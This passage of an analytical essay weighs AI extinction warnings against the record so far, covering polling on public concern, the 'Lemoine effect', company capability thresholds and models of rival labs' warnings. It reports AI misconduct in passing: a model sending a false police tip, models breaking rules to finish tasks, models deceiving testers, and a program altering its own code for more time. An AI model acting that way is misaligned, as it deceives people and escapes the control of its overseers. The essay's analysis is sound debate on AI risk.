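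In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable". Such delays suggest that other incidents remain unknown.

These incidents are hits for anyone who warned that AI systems would evade limits. They are weaker evidence for the warning about extinction, because many sceptics also expected trouble. In 2023 some scientists told The Christian Science Monitor that the real danger was trusting computers that were not smart enough. A program that breaks a rule to finish a task is consistent with both views. Such incidents would support the extinction warning more strongly if models deliberately hid their rule-breaking and did so more often as they became more capable.

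Some predicted kinds of deliberate AI misuse have also now occurred. Fox notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, discussed AI-assisted hacking in largely hypothetical terms. The 2026 edition describes real cases, including state-backed attackers who had AI carry out parts of an attack on its own.

### The catastrophe that has not happened

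No AI catastrophe of the kind in these warnings has occurred. How much that counts against a warner depends on the probability and deadline they gave. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is 10% over ten years, a sceptic's is 0.1%, and an observer initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right. By the updating method used earlier for quiet years, one year without a catastrophe moves the odds from 50:50 to about 50.3:49.7 in the sceptic's favour. If there is still no catastrophe by 2036, the odds will be only about 53:47 in the sceptic's favour.

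A bolder forecast would lose much more, but only if it included a probability. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the debate of September 2026, posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" covers both a 1% and a 90% chance, so if 2030 passed without a catastrophe, his supporters and critics could still disagree about what he had meant.

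Some warnings also depend on a condition. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that building AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. Years without a disaster before anyone builds such a system aren't evidence against that claim. The dispute with sceptics such as Newport is partly about whether companies can build it at all, and tests of present systems can at least show how fast they are improving.

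The list of past predictions in Palladium also needs some care, because any surviving record of extinction warnings contains only false alarms. If one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. A long list of false alarms about extinction is therefore poor evidence on whether the next warning is false, though this bias doesn't make any warning about AI more likely to be true. The bias also doesn't apply to failed predictions of mass starvation or poisoned land, which would have left survivors.

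The warners' own figures are not well founded either. Jones complains about the "constant use of round numbers", and he is right that 10% has no record of similar events behind it, whereas volcanologists at Guadeloupe had at least five earlier steam eruptions to consider. A warner could split the claim into steps, as an event tree does, and estimate the chance that companies build such a system by a given year, that it develops harmful aims, that nobody notices, and that it can overcome resistance. Critics could then dispute a particular step.

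For cheap precautions, the exact probability of extinction may not matter. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, the measure is worth taking at a cost of up to 1% of the loss from extinction. If the risk is 0.1%, the limit is 0.01%, which would still justify considerable spending on tests and monitoring. Halting AI development is different because it could also delay medical and economic benefits. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow their most advanced research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought he had not gone far enough.

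### Have people stopped listening?

If repeated AI warnings had produced a cry-wolf effect, concern should have fallen as they accumulated. The best series comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth":

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
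| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | not stated |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

The figures come from YouGov (2023) for April 2023, YouGov (2023) for that November, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for 2024 and YouGov (2025) for the last two. Concern fell by about ten points in twenty months and then regained most of that. The fall could be a cry-wolf effect, or it could reflect the end of the publicity around the 2023 letters. Most polls of this size have a margin of error of three or four points, so the rise in 2025 is only a little larger than chance would usually produce.

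More recent polls show no general loss of concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, found that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard the same warnings for three years, so politics probably explains the difference better than fatigue does.

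After the September warnings, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The question's wording differs from YouGov's, so the 73% can't be added to the table. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Many people evidently took the danger seriously without trusting the executives.

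Gallup (2026) shows the same dip and recovery on a broader question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. But people may worry about jobs or fake videos without having heard any warning about extinction.

None of these polls measures compliance. Nobody has compared similar people who heard many AI warnings with people who heard few, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare. There is no good evidence that repeated warnings have dulled the public's response, but the polls can't rule out that concern would have risen further without the earlier warnings. Ball describes "political scrambling" after Coxon's posts, although he thinks the claims were nothing new. That scrambling would not have happened if officials had learned to ignore such warnings.

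### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, names a pattern after him. Someone who is easily alarmed raises a concern about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. When the technology improves, the concern is hard to raise again because people have learned to see it as silly.

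The Lemoine effect makes people stop believing in a danger, whoever warns of it. They mistakenly treat evidence about a weak system as evidence about a stronger one. *Should we cry “wolf”?*, an online discussion of whether to raise the alarm over weak systems, compares a weak system to a chihuahua-sized wolf, whose harmlessness is little evidence that a full-grown wolf is harmless. One participant suggested shouting "let's prepare for real wolf", which keeps the warning accurate about today's danger.

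Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is a list of signs that, in their view, people once expected to cause alarm. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about stealing nuclear codes, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the people testing them, and a research program tried to change its own code to get more time. They write that the world did nothing in response. That is too sweeping for 2026, when Anthropic restricted a model and then suspended internet access after incidents much smaller than a cyber-attack. The list also can't show that early false alarms caused the inaction, since people may have thought the incidents minor.

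Warnings about hacking are a partial counterexample. Many people laughed at OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, and some repeated the joke when Anthropic restricted Mythos. Yet Zvi wrote that key people who had once refused to believe the warnings now believed them, and that the major companies were cooperating. Officials could see the model's results, which seems to have mattered more than the reputation of earlier warnings. The Lemoine effect is more plausible for AI consciousness, which no test can settle. Companies also now instruct their chatbots not to make confident claims about being conscious, so a chatbot's statements on the subject are almost no evidence.

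### Companies' own thresholds

AI companies use *capability levels* to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own levels, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached one. Under OpenAI's framework, as revised in 2025, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them even during development. A level tied to an action in this way works like a step in a graded alert.

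OpenAI rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the AI Security Institute judged that its December results supported the rating. Outsiders can best judge a warning in cases like this, where a public body has separately tested the same ability.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company can meet it by observing such a speed-up or by expecting one. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed such a speed-up in its current models.

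If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a company that waits for proof may have too little time left to respond, as officials did at Armero. Acting on expectation reduces that risk, but outsiders can't check an expectation. They could check it later if Anthropic published how large a speed-up it expected, by what date and with what probability. Without those figures, a year with no visible speed-up could mean that the company was wrong, that it was early, or that its precautions worked.

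A company's private threshold may also be too high for the public. Delaying a model costs the company revenue, while most of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on other people, as with the tour operators at Whakaari. Critics such as Jones suspect the opposite bias, that companies announce dangers to impress investors. Both incentives exist and needn't cancel out, because a company could talk freely about distant dangers at little expense while setting a high threshold for any warning level that would delay a product.

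### Warnings between rival laboratories

When one AI company warns another, the recipient may also suspect a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses two competing laboratories that each have a private early-warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

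The first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories keep their thresholds for acting too high because they fear falling behind in the race. Suppose that a safety project costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50. Under the cost–loss rule, each laboratory should start the project once the probability of the loss reaches 2%. If acting alone also makes a laboratory fall behind its rival, at a further cost of 9, its threshold rises to 20%. Between 2% and 20%, both would gain by acting together, but neither will act first.

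The second result is that if a rival suspects a laboratory of showing only its most alarming evidence to strengthen a warning, the rival will discount everything it sees. A warning can be as credible as possible only if the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

A made-up example shows why partial checking isn't enough. Suppose that a rival puts the chance of serious danger at 5%. An honest laboratory would find alarming evidence half the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the other laboratory is dishonest and would fake the evidence whenever it had none. After seeing the evidence, the rival should estimate the danger as follows:

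| Share of faked evidence that the rival could detect | Rival's estimate after a warning that passes its checks |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Half | 14% |
| 90% | 26% |
| All | 34% |

If the rival would act only above 20%, it will do nothing even if it can catch half of the fake warnings. A true warning will get it to act only if it can catch most of them.

A disaster small enough to survive might not end the race, even though Chernobyl changed views of nuclear power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from another model that such a "warning shot" would change little by itself. When the winner takes nearly everything, each competitor still loses by slowing down alone. The warning can even speed up the race if each believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival does. If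 it counts a disaster as a loss of 100, the lower risk makes winning worth an extra 10. If the warning shot convinces it that the loss would be 300, winning is worth an extra 30.

This resembles an alert that provokes the other side. Marcus thinks something like it has already happened, because talk of imminent, world-changing AI helped make companies rich and governments eager to control the technology. His account is plausible, but investors and governments could also see the products improving, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed.

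In the race model, a warning shot helps only if it changes the competitors' pay-offs, for example by making them liable for the harm they cause. Shared testing could address the separate problem of trust, because a company might believe a government's result when it would not believe a competitor's. The AI Security Institute expects to test leading models from other companies on its hardest networks. Trust would be harder to establish between countries, because Chinese laboratories might doubt a British or American test as much as a rival company's.
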